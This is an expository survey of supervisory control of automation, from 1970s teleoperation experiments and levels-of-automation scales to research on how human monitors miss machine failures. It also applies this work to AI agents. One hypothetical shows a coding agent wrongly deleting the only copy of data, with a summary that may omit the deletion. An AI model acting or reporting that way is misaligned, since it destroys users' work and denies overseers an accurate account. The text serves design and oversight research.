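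The 1979 report's own list ends differently, with the supervisor trusting the subordinate to act as directed after planning, teaching, monitoring and correcting. Trust is an odd task to list, since people can't simply decide to trust something, and McCandlish's operators evidently trusted only routines that worked. Learning from what happened is a better task because it gives the supervisor a reason to trust some routines and keep watching others.

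### SUPERMAN against manual control

Ferrell and Sheridan had sketched a graph with guessed curves, in which direct control was quickest when there was little delay and the computer's ideal share of the decisions grew with the delay. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan used SUPERMAN to test supervisory control with no delay, when it should have helped least.

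The operators fetched a tool from a rack, put it back, removed a nut, sorted 13 objects into two buckets, turned a valve and dug with a shovel. They did each task under supervisory control and with four kinds of manual control. In two of these, they set the speed of the arm's joints, with switches in one and a joystick in the other. In the other two, they used a master arm, with and without force feedback.

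Supervisory control was more efficient than both kinds of speed control and the master arm without force feedback. Only the master arm with force feedback, Goertz's original arrangement, was slightly faster, but its operators made more errors. The graph was therefore roughly right only for the best manual equipment. The computer could in principle have copied the best human movement and been at least as fast, but it spent time on calculations and followed rigid paths, while people adapted their movements as they went.

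The advantage was larger when the operator had less to do before the computer could start. Tasks involving the tool rack gained the most, because the rack was always in the same place and the operator only had to press one button. A nut could be anywhere on the board, so the operator had to guide the hand to it first. Untrained people gained more than trained ones, which makes sense because the computer's part of the job took the same time whoever pressed the button.

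Supervisory control produced fewer errors than manual control throughout, but it introduced a new kind, in which operators occasionally pressed the wrong button and the arm put the object in the wrong bucket. Under manual control, a slip of the hand might drop something. In this case the arm carried out the wrong instruction correctly, so neither its force sensors nor its program could detect the mistake.

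Only three people did four of the tasks, and only one did the valve and the digging. The experienced operator was Brooks, who had built the system and had more than 200 hours of practice. The results are enough to show that a computer can help even without a delay, but not how much it would help an average operator doing a diver's work. Brooks and Sheridan also noticed afterward that people had asked for rests between manual runs because of fatigue and boredom, while the supervisory trials had been run back to back without complaint. They suggested that supervisory control would be less tiring over long periods, but they hadn't tested this. The runs were short, and the operator had something to set up every minute or so, unlike one who watches for hours.

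They left experiments with a delay for later and expected supervisory control to do even better in them. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, tested a similar system with no delay and with a 3-second delay, and found an advantage in both cases.

### Slow overseers of fast machines

An overseer can be slow to respond because of distance, or because they are reading, thinking or looking after something else. Either way, they can make the machine wait for them or give it larger pieces of work. Waiting preserves control if nothing gets worse in the meantime. Larger pieces save time, but the overseer may learn about a mistake only when the piece is finished. The right size therefore depends on how reliably the machine can do the work and how much damage it could do before anyone checks.

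The formula also applies fairly well to AI agents. Suppose a coding agent takes 40 actions in 2 minutes, and its user needs 15 seconds to check each one. Checking every action adds 10 minutes of waiting. Checking four stages of ten actions each would add only 1 minute, but only if a stage takes no longer to check than a single action. By the time the user checks a stage, its first nine actions have also already happened.

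An overseer may also be unreachable. Brooks and Sheridan wanted an underwater vehicle to be able to carry on, stop or return to the surface by itself if it lost its link. Someone has to choose between those responses in advance, and stopping is the safe choice only if the vehicle isn't supporting something.

The comparison with agents fails in the middle of a task, while the machine is carrying it out. SUPERMAN's subtasks were well defined. To find out whether a nut was off, the arm turned it half a turn and pulled, and if the nut didn't come away, the arm tried again. Requests to an agent, such as "tidy up this code", rarely come with as good a test. People had also taught or written the arm's programs step by step, so an operator who saw it do something strange could look up the instruction responsible. Nobody writes an agent's steps in advance. In the 1970s, Sheridan held that engineers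 automate what they understand and can predict, and hope that the supervisor will take care of the rest. An agent also does some of the work that engineers don't understand or can't predict.

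## The ten levels of automation of Sheridan and Verplank

SUPERMAN's operator could run a stored routine or take over and move the arm by hand, but designers can choose many arrangements between those two. The computer might suggest a movement and leave the operator to make it, ask permission before making it, or start after a pause unless the operator objects. In 1978 Sheridan and his MIT colleague William Verplank ranked ten such arrangements by how much they left to the computer. Engineers still use levels of automation for cars, and now for AI agents, although critics have urged them to stop for more than a decade.

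### A scale for undersea work

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed what engineers knew about controlling underwater vehicles remotely, especially their arms and sensors. The ten-level scale of automation takes up a small part of the report's 188 pages. Most of the rest covers undersea tasks, control hardware, programming languages for manipulators, human performance and theories of supervisory control.

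Divers were close to the limit of how deep they could work, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. Remote arms were safer but clumsy, especially in murky water. The realistic plan was to add a little computer help and increase it over the years, so engineers needed a way to describe amounts of help between none and total.

Many people now quote a reworded scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published 22 years later in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). The table paraphrases both versions.

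| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
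| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The same |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards | The same |
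| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | The same |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides to | The same |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

At level 1 of the 1978 scale, a machine still does the physical work, because the job is on the seabed and the person is elsewhere. The 2000 version is for systems of any kind, so its level 1 is a person working without help. PetroWiki, the online encyclopedia of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, and Designing Buildings, a construction website, both publish versions in which a machine carries out the work at level 1. In the air traffic control version on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, the computer ranks the alternatives at level 3. "Level 3" can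 therefore mean a ranking, a shortlist or a single suggestion, depending on the version.

The change at level 6 matters more for oversight, because "plenty of time" means the person will be able to stop the action, while a "limited time" might be two seconds, which may be too short to stop it.

### What the person can still do

Suppose an underwater vehicle detects a leaking valve on a pipeline. Up to level 4, the computer only gives advice, and the valve stays open until the operator acts.

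At level 5, the computer displays a request to close the valve and waits for approval, so the pipe keeps leaking if the operator is away. At level 6, the computer displays a warning that the valve will close in 30 seconds, then closes it unless the operator intervenes. An attentive operator can stop the action at either level, but the levels differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, which is likely to be common when the operator is busy or bored.

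At level 7, the software sends the operator a message that the valve closed at 14:02. The operator can no longer prevent the closure, but can reopen the valve if that would undo any harm. At level 8, the software records the same information in a log, which the operator has to think to check. At level 9, the software might report only closures that changed the pressure by more than a set amount, so an empty screen could mean that nothing happened or that the software didn't report a closure. At level 10, in the 2000 version, the operator gets no information and has no say.

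A system's nominal level can differ from its level in practice. If the operator needs 40 seconds to look up, read the message and check the pressure, a 30-second veto window is too short for an informed decision, and the system is effectively at level 7.

At level 5 the human is in the loop, and at level 6 the human is on the loop. The scale treats each action as a single event, so it has no level for a machine that starts at once but can still be interrupted, even though levels 7 to 10 seem to match "out of the loop". SUPERMAN and a robot mower both act without asking, but the person keeps some control during the action. SUPERMAN's operator could halt a routine halfway by pulling on the control stick, and the mower's owner can press stop.

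### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number also treats a job as one piece of work, although a computer can do a lot of one part and none of another. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

- Acquiring information, such as reading a sensor or pointing a camera.
- Analysing it, for instance by predicting where a trend will lead.
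- Deciding what to do.
- Acting on the decision.

A car's satellite navigation automatically acquires its position and the traffic reports, and predicts the journey time. At the deciding stage it offers a few routes or recommends one, which is level 3 or 4 on the 2000 scale. The driver does everything at the action stage. A robot mower, by contrast, is highly automated at all four stages. Rating the navigation system with a single number would mean averaging very high automation at some stages with none at another, and the result would not describe any of the stages.

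The ten levels fit the deciding stage best, since most of them concern who selects an action and who approves it. For the other stages, "low" or "high" automation is usually a better description.

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a procedure for choosing the levels. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and considers how it would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, skills and tendency to rely too much on the machine. These primary criteria come first because automation changes a person's work as well as removing some of it, and can give the person new things to coordinate. The designer then considers secondary criteria, including the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and adjusts the level. The criteria are sensible, but a designer who finds that a higher level would reduce both workload and awareness still has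 to decide which matters more.

### Levels for cars

The best-known descendant of the scale is J3016, a standard from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. The US road safety regulator has adopted its six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 nobody has to take over while those conditions hold. At Level 5 the car can drive itself anywhere a human could.

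J3016 has no equivalent of the levels where the machine needs approval or allows time for a veto, because a moving car can't wait for permission to steer. The person's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3, where the car takes over watching the road from the driver.

Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, criticize Level 2 in particular. At this level, the driver has to supervise the system, judge whether it suits the road, and take over immediately if necessary. They call these tasks leftovers because the manufacturer automates what it can and gives the driver the rest, whether or not a person can do it well. They compare the driver to someone who shares an assignment with a colleague. Only the colleague has the instructions, but the other person may have to finish the work without notice and will be blamed if it fails.

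All five fatal Tesla crashes that Canellas and Haga count involved Level 2 systems. That alone doesn't show that Level 2 is more dangerous than ordinary driving, since they give no crash rates for comparison, and many US states allowed nothing higher without formal regulation. Their better argument is that the standard assigns the driver a job without regard to whether a person can do it.

SAE defends J3016 as a classification that imposes no requirements, but it has gaps even as a classification. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intended the system to do, and the standard doesn't require anyone to measure it. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that J3016 excludes automatic emergency braking. A car can therefore brake hard without the driver's approval and still count as Level 0, although the braking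 would be at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Drivers also have trouble with the categories. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a paper from MIT's AgeLab, proposes replacing them with "driving" and "riding" for consumers. These terms omit nearly all the detail an engineer would want, but they make clear whether the person in the front seat has to watch the road.

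### User roles for AI agents

The five roles that Feng and colleagues define for users of AI agents also form a scale, from the least autonomous agent to the most.

| Role of the user | Who does the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and works; the agent helps on request | The agent takes no action unless the user invokes it or approves a suggestion |
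| 2. Collaborator | Both plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel | Edit the plan or the agent's work, or take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice | Pause it, comment and request changes, perhaps with no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approve, refuse or supply something missing, such as a password |
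| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | Read the activity log or use an emergency off-switch |

They illustrate the roles with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the agent's model and tools the same throughout. An operator does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports. A collaborator might give the agent the reading and keep the data analysis. When the user is a consultant, the agent leads the work but checks its references with the user. When the user is an approver, the agent asks for a key if an analysis tool requires one, and later asks the user to confirm the format of the report. An observer receives a finished report.

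Sheridan and Verplank's levels are ordered by who has the final say over an action, while these roles describe what the user contributes to the work. A user who moves from role 2 to role 3 may lose the important ability to take over. The observer has slightly more control than the person at level 10, because the observer can still stop the agent with an off-switch, though only by ending all of its activity.

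Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure an agent's level, which J3016 lacks. A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help from a user. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, the tester first lets a user approve or refuse actions, then allows consultation, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. An outside body could use the result when issuing a certificate that caps the agent's autonomy, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings.

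The test doesn't quite match their definition of autonomy as a design choice. An agent that fails the first round gets the same score whether it wasn't good enough or it stopped to ask a question, as its developer designed it to, and nobody answered.

### A coding agent in three settings

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a test is failing and fix it. The agent reads the error message, opens some files, and concludes that old data in a folder is causing the failure. It selects a command to delete the folder. The conclusion is wrong, and the folder holds the only copy of some useful data. The table shows what the programmer controls at each stage in three possible settings.

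| Stage | Asks before each command | Asks only about risky commands | Reports at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The agent picks the files; the programmer can refuse a command to read one | The agent reads freely | The agent reads freely |
| Analysing it | The agent does it and may explain its conclusion | The same | The same, but the programmer reads the explanation afterwards |
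| Deciding | Level 5 | Level 5 for risky commands, level 7 or 8 for the rest | Level 7, 8 or 9, depending on the report |
| Acting | The computer runs the command | The same | The same |

An agent that asks before each command can't delete the folder without permission. But the mistake occurred at the analysis stage, which is highly automated in all three settings, and the programmer approves only the resulting command. A programmer who opens the folder will probably notice the problem, but one who reads only the agent's explanation may find it convincing, because the same reasoning led the agent to choose the command.

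If the agent asks only about risky commands, the outcome depends on what counts as risky. A rule that covers deletion will produce a request, and the programmer may take it more seriously if requests are rare. But if the agent runs a clean-up script that happens to delete the folder, a rule that looks only for the delete command won't detect the deletion. Other software, or the agent itself, could instead judge the risk and decide whether to ask. The ten levels include a computer that decides whether to tell the person afterwards (level 9), but not one that decides whether to consult the person beforehand. Feng and colleagues list this decision as an open problem, because an agent may not reliably recognize which actions are consequential.

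By the time an agent reports at the end of its work, it has already deleted the folder. The agent is at level 7 if the report lists every command, and at level 8 if the programmer has to open a log to see them. If the model writes a summary and selects what to include, the agent is at level 9, and the summary may omit the deletion. A backup would make the deletion much less serious, but neither the ten levels nor the four stages account for backups.

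The user roles fit two of the settings fairly well. A programmer whose agent asks only about risky commands is an approver, and one who gets a report at the end is close to an observer, though they can often interrupt the agent with a message. The agent that asks before each command is harder to place, because planning and permission are separate things and the scale has one number for both. This agent does all the planning, like the agents in roles 3 to 5, but Feng and colleagues treat having to consult the user before each action as a sign of low autonomy.

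### One number for many functions

Critics made this complaint long before coding agents existed. In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called levels of autonomy attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development, according to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020). A year later, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods included levels among the "deadly myths" of autonomous systems. They distinguished a machine's ability to manage without help from its freedom to choose what to do. A robot can have a lot of one and little of the other, so it has no obvious place on a single scale from manual to automatic.

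Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group, which reported in 2013 that several airlines had first set rigid levels of automation for their pilots. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, which don't fall in a single order from least to most automated, so the airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

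Jamieson and Skraaning's other example is a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, held by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. A speaker from the oil services company Schlumberger described the levels and asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson was so surprised that he stood up to check he had understood. The response at one workshop is weak evidence, and PetroWiki, which the same society runs, still calls Sheridan and Verplank's list the most comprehensive. The airlines' experience is stronger evidence, because they had used levels in daily operations before giving them up.

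Defenders of the levels reply that nobody has to use one number for a whole system, since the four-stage model already allows a separate level for each stage. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treats the level as one of several design choices, alongside which function to automate and when. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate the risk of AI agents using Feng and colleagues' roles and twelve other ratings, including how far the agent's access extends and whether anyone can undo its actions. A "high" on any of the twelve puts the agent in the top risk tier, so an agent whose actions are irreversible is in that tier even if a user directs every step.

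Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will make the idea of levels work. If each stage, function and situation gets its own level, the result may describe one system very well but be of little use for understanding others. That is a serious problem for a researcher who wants general laws, but much less of one for a programmer setting an agent's permissions. The rule "Ask before deleting, edit freely and report" assigns level 5 to deleting and level 7 to editing, and it is useful even if it applies only to this agent.

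### Automation and control at the same time

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects that the scale makes automation and human control look like opposites, so that any increase in one must reduce the other. He admits that his own textbook drew them that way. He now puts them on separate axes, which gives four combinations:

- High automation with low control suits airbags and pacemakers, which have to act faster than a person could.
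- Low automation with high control suits playing the piano or riding a bicycle, where doing it yourself is the point.
- Low automation with low control describes a mousetrap, and also a land mine.
- High automation with high control is usually the best aim for complex tasks. A surgical robot, for example, can let a surgeon make more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach.

He doesn't think more human control is always better. Aircraft interlocks, for example, prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground. His example of too much automation is software on the Boeing 737 MAX that designers left out of the manual and that pilots had not learned to override.

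For any single decision, though, automation does trade off against human control. Before deleting the folder, the agent either waits for the programmer or doesn't. Shneiderman's surgeon decides where to cut and the robot steadies the cut, so control and automation are high at different stages. His diagram is therefore closer to the four-stage model than his criticism of levels suggests.

But he is right that people at the same level can have very different amounts of control. At level 7, one programmer may get a clear list of changes and a button that reverses each one, while another may get a paragraph of text and no backup. The scale specifies when the computer involves the person, and a designer can greatly improve the person's control without changing when that happens.

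### What a level can predict

Human factors researchers once hoped that designers could use the level of automation to predict how well an operator would perform. Jamieson and Skraaning think the evidence for this is poor. A 2014 analysis of 18 experiments found a pattern, but they see little sign of it in the few experiments with participants other than students, or in their own study of licensed nuclear operators. They suspect that the concept itself is at fault and that more data will not fix it. Researchers have had many scales to test, and *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* compares proposals going back to the end of the 1950s.

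Sheridan has defended his scale by making only modest claims for it. Canellas and Haga quote him in 2018 saying that he never intended levels as "a prescription for designing automation", and that the categories for cars were an example of levels that didn't suit their context. Shneiderman recounts that Sheridan had already remarked in 2000 that people took the descriptions more seriously than expected. This is a fair defence of the 1978 scale, but it works less well for the four-stage model, which Sheridan and two colleagues presented in 2000 as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far.

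Other defenders want to keep the predictions and improve them. David Kaber, a human factors researcher, accepts that the experimental results are inconsistent, but argues that levels are useful and that designers have nothing better. He wants more detailed scales and warns against abandoning the whole approach. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the approach is 65 years old, and that lacking a replacement is no reason to trust a model that predicts badly. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, is more hopeful. He helped develop the four-stage model, and thinks that simplifying some parts of the theory and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns.

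Jamieson and Skraaning make the stronger case about prediction, but an overseer can still use the level to tell what will happen if they do nothing. At level 5 the folder stays where it is, at level 6 it disappears when the time runs out, and at level 7 it has already gone. The overseer can check this before starting the agent, without an experiment. Experiments are needed to find out whether a person at level 5 will actually read the request, or one at level 6 will look up in time, because that depends on how people behave when they watch machines.

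## Laboratory tests of people who monitor automation

Radar operators on British anti-submarine aircraft in the Second World War watched a screen for hours, looking for faint spots that might be submarines, and they missed some. The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a watch should last. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job and published the results in 1948. In later experiments, people monitored automation that the experimenters deliberately made fail.

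### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's apparatus was a blank dial with one pointer, which moved a small step every second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. The participant sat alone for two hours and had to press a key at every double jump. Each half-hour contained 12 double jumps, spaced 45 seconds to 10 minutes apart.

In the main experiment, 25 men missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement, and nearly all of it came by the second half-hour. A telephone call halfway through, asking the participant to do even better, restored performance for a while, so tiredness alone doesn't explain the decline. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest prevented it. Researchers have since found a vigilance decrement in people who look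 for intrusions into computer networks, drive semi-automated trains or control industrial processes.

Someone who still catches 72% of rare signals after two hours is worth having, though not as the only protection against a fatal error. But unlike Mackworth's participants, most overseers have a machine doing the job for them and other work to do.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on Mackworth's work in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate partly because they think operators are unreliable, yet operators are left with the tasks that designers can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

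Bainbridge thought people would struggle to do either. Even a motivated person can't keep watching a process in which almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. If the computer decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the operator can't check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

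To take over, operators need manual skill and knowledge of what the process has been doing. The skill fades without use, and they get the knowledge by controlling the process. They also tend to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge pointed out that many supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on training.

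The paper makes an argument and contains no experiment. Researchers have since tested its claims about monitoring far more thoroughly than its claim about lost skill. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) call the experimental evidence for the claim about lost skill scarce. A proper test would have one group rely on the automation for a long time while a similar group worked without it, which is hard to arrange.

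Studies of forgetting offer some indirect evidence. In a 1958 experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, people learned to keep a model plane level and pointing straight ahead, then came back one or two years later. For the first 15 minutes they did worse than at the end of their training. People generally retain this kind of steering skill well, and forget step-by-step procedures more easily. The retention of steering skill is only mildly reassuring, because an operator who takes over in an emergency may not have 15 minutes to practise.

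### Complacency and automation bias

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 24 non-pilots did three cockpit tasks on a computer. They kept a cursor on a target, managed the fuel in a set of tanks, and watched engine gauges. An automated system also monitored the gauges, and participants had to step in whenever it missed a malfunction.

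There were 16 malfunctions every 10 minutes. The automation always caught 14 for some participants and always caught 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every 10 minutes. Participants whose automation stayed at one rate noticed about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose automation alternated. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

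Researchers call this complacency, meaning that people check a machine less than they should because it seems to be working. Automation that missed 7 of 16 malfunctions made people about as complacent as automation that missed 2. The participants seem to have settled into a routine that depended more on how predictable the machine was than on how many malfunctions it caught.

A rough calculation with these averages shows how much this could matter. The steady, better automation missed 2 malfunctions in 16, and its overseer would notice 33% of those, so together they would catch about 14.7. The alternating automation missed 4.5 on average, but its overseer would notice 82% of them, for a total of about 15.2. The worse machine would have been part of the slightly better team. (Nobody should make a machine worse for this reason, but it does show that a machine's own success rate is a poor guide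 to how many errors get through.)

In a second experiment, with the gauges as their only task, people detected failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. "Complacency" is therefore a slightly unfair word, since an operator with three tasks can't watch all of them at once. An employer who gives an overseer extra duties because the machine only needs watching may make the overseer worse at detecting failures. Mackworth's participants also had no extra duties, and their performance still declined, but their signals were much rarer and their sessions were longer.

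Real equipment fails even less often. Later experimenters had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and tested whether they would detect an automation failure that occurred only once in three sessions. Realistic levels of automation reliability severely impaired monitoring, which got worse as people gained experience with the system.

Complacent people don't check the machine, whereas people with automation bias may check and still accept its output, or assume that all is well because it gives no alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges could not. When the aid did not report an event that the gauges showed, students with the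 aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already found both kinds of error among airline pilots in a simulator.

### Recovering after the automation fails

An overseer who notices a failure still has to take over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in a 1995 experiment in which students did a car navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The five conditions ranged from students deciding alone to the program deciding everything. Then the program failed, and the students had to decide without it.

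Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others, but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, and thought the most likely cause was the change from solving a problem to watching the system's solution appear. People also remember actions less well when they didn't choose them. The students did better at intermediate levels of automation, so Endsley and Kiris recommended keeping the person partly involved.

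David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Endsley found a similar pattern in 2000 with students who operated a simulated telerobot. They varied how much of the work the computer did and tested the students in normal operation and after a failure. With more automation, routine performance tended to improve and the work felt easier, but the students' situation awareness and their performance after a failure tended to get worse.

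Neither experiment gave people a second task, so divided attention can't fully explain the out-of-the-loop problem. In the gauge experiments, undistracted people had no trouble noticing a failure. Noticing a failure is easier than recovering from it, because a participant can see that a needle is in the wrong place without knowing how it got there.

People may monitor better when they keep a small part in the decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a weapons experiment in which, under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

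### Pooling 18 experiments

By 2014 there were enough experiments of this kind for Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues to combine them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They used the name "lumberjack effect" for the pattern they expected, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) write in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the 18 experiments were selected because each compared different degrees of automation and measured performance on the automated task, along with performance after an unexpected failure, situation awareness or both. The meta-analysis does not quite match this description, since several of the 18 have no figure for routine performance or for one of the other measures. A higher degree of automation meant a higher level of automation, or automation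 of a later stage of the work.

Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment. If two conditions differed significantly, the team ranked the better one higher; otherwise, the two tied. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is +1 if the measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls every time, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

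| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of the four. Situation awareness got worse in five experiments, was unaffected in four and improved in two. The telerobot experiment fitted the expected pattern on every measure, with +0.32 for routine performance, −0.41 after a failure, −0.78 for workload and −0.63 for situation awareness. These numbers don't measure how much worse people got, because a small but significant difference counts the same as a very large one.

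The best-known finding comes from six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The team concluded that people are much more vulnerable to a failure once the machine chooses what to do, and advised designers who worry about failures to keep the operator involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They also found no medium level of automation that avoided the added risk, since each increase seemed to bring some.

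This finding is plausible and agrees with the weapons experiment, but the −0.90 is much less secure than it looks. Only two of the six experiments had results for performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same German research group, which included two of the meta-analysis's authors.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke see the same danger in AI systems that help people make decisions. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, they argue that designers often automate the person's analysis when they meant to support it, which can turn the decision-maker into a passive supervisor.

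In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Wickens himself called the trade-off "far from inevitable". He cited a 2010 analysis of earlier studies, in which he and four colleagues reported that automation could improve routine work without necessarily harming people's response when it failed. He suggested that clear displays could help, as could training people to expect surprises and understand the automation's logic. In a 2021 talk for NASA, he again said that making the automation's workings visible could reduce the harm.

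### Nuclear crews with automated procedures

Almost all the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that the results applied to professionals. They reanalysed four simulator studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018).

In one study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. Process experts looked for moments when the crew had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After examining those more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not declined as expected. In another study, from 1998, they couldn't establish how automated the scenarios were. They tried counting the automatic controllers, programs and protections at work, and timing them, but could justify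 almost any ranking of the scenarios by choosing a suitable formula.

The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a written operating procedure a computer carried out. In the first, people worked faster with automated procedures in routine conditions, and automation had no significant effect on their response to failures, situation awareness or workload. But most participants were engineers. They also worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures.

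The second study became the centre of the dispute. Eight crews of licensed operators worked in a full-scale simulator in Norway, under a manual condition and three degrees of automation. Each scenario began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 small control valves. One of these failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew could deal with the stuck valve by closing another valve, the block valve. A disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system back into use, so the same fault caused trouble again. Each crew did four versions of the scenario, with different valves failing.

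*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reported that more automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve had failed, not the automation, which was helping the crew to manage the fault. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives wrong advice, and one might expect better automation to help when something else fails. Jamieson and Skraaning could answer that the stuck valve also prevented the automated procedure from continuing, and that real automation often runs into trouble because equipment it depends on has failed. That is true, but a crew whose computer stops is in a different position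 from one whose computer recommends the wrong step without indicating any doubt.

The improvement in situation awareness is the weakest part of Jamieson and Skraaning's case. Wickens and colleagues also disputed how it was measured. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The usual method is to pause the simulation, blank the screens and ask operators about the system's current state. Jamieson and Skraaning reasonably wanted to avoid interrupting the crews, but ratings made at the end can't show what an operator knew when the fault appeared.

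The operators' opinions fitted the lumberjack effect. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with the system and more out-of-the-loop difficulty. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight because performance didn't show the same effect, and thought the crews might have been unused to the new automation or disliked it. But professionals may notice a problem before it is serious enough to affect their performance, so the ratings deserve more attention than they got.

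Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis much greater statistical power, and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. The added data largely answer the objection about the small number of crews, but the study still lacks a measure of routine performance and a failure of the automation itself.

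So the study is good evidence that a trained crew can still handle a fault in the plant when a procedure is automated. It provides much less evidence about whether the crew would catch an error in the procedure system.

### Students, professionals and rare failures

Kaber, who had led the telerobot experiment and wanted to refine the levels of automation, took a middle position. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he agreed that researchers should study the problems that designers of real systems face, and thought that teamwork and trust probably affect the outcome.

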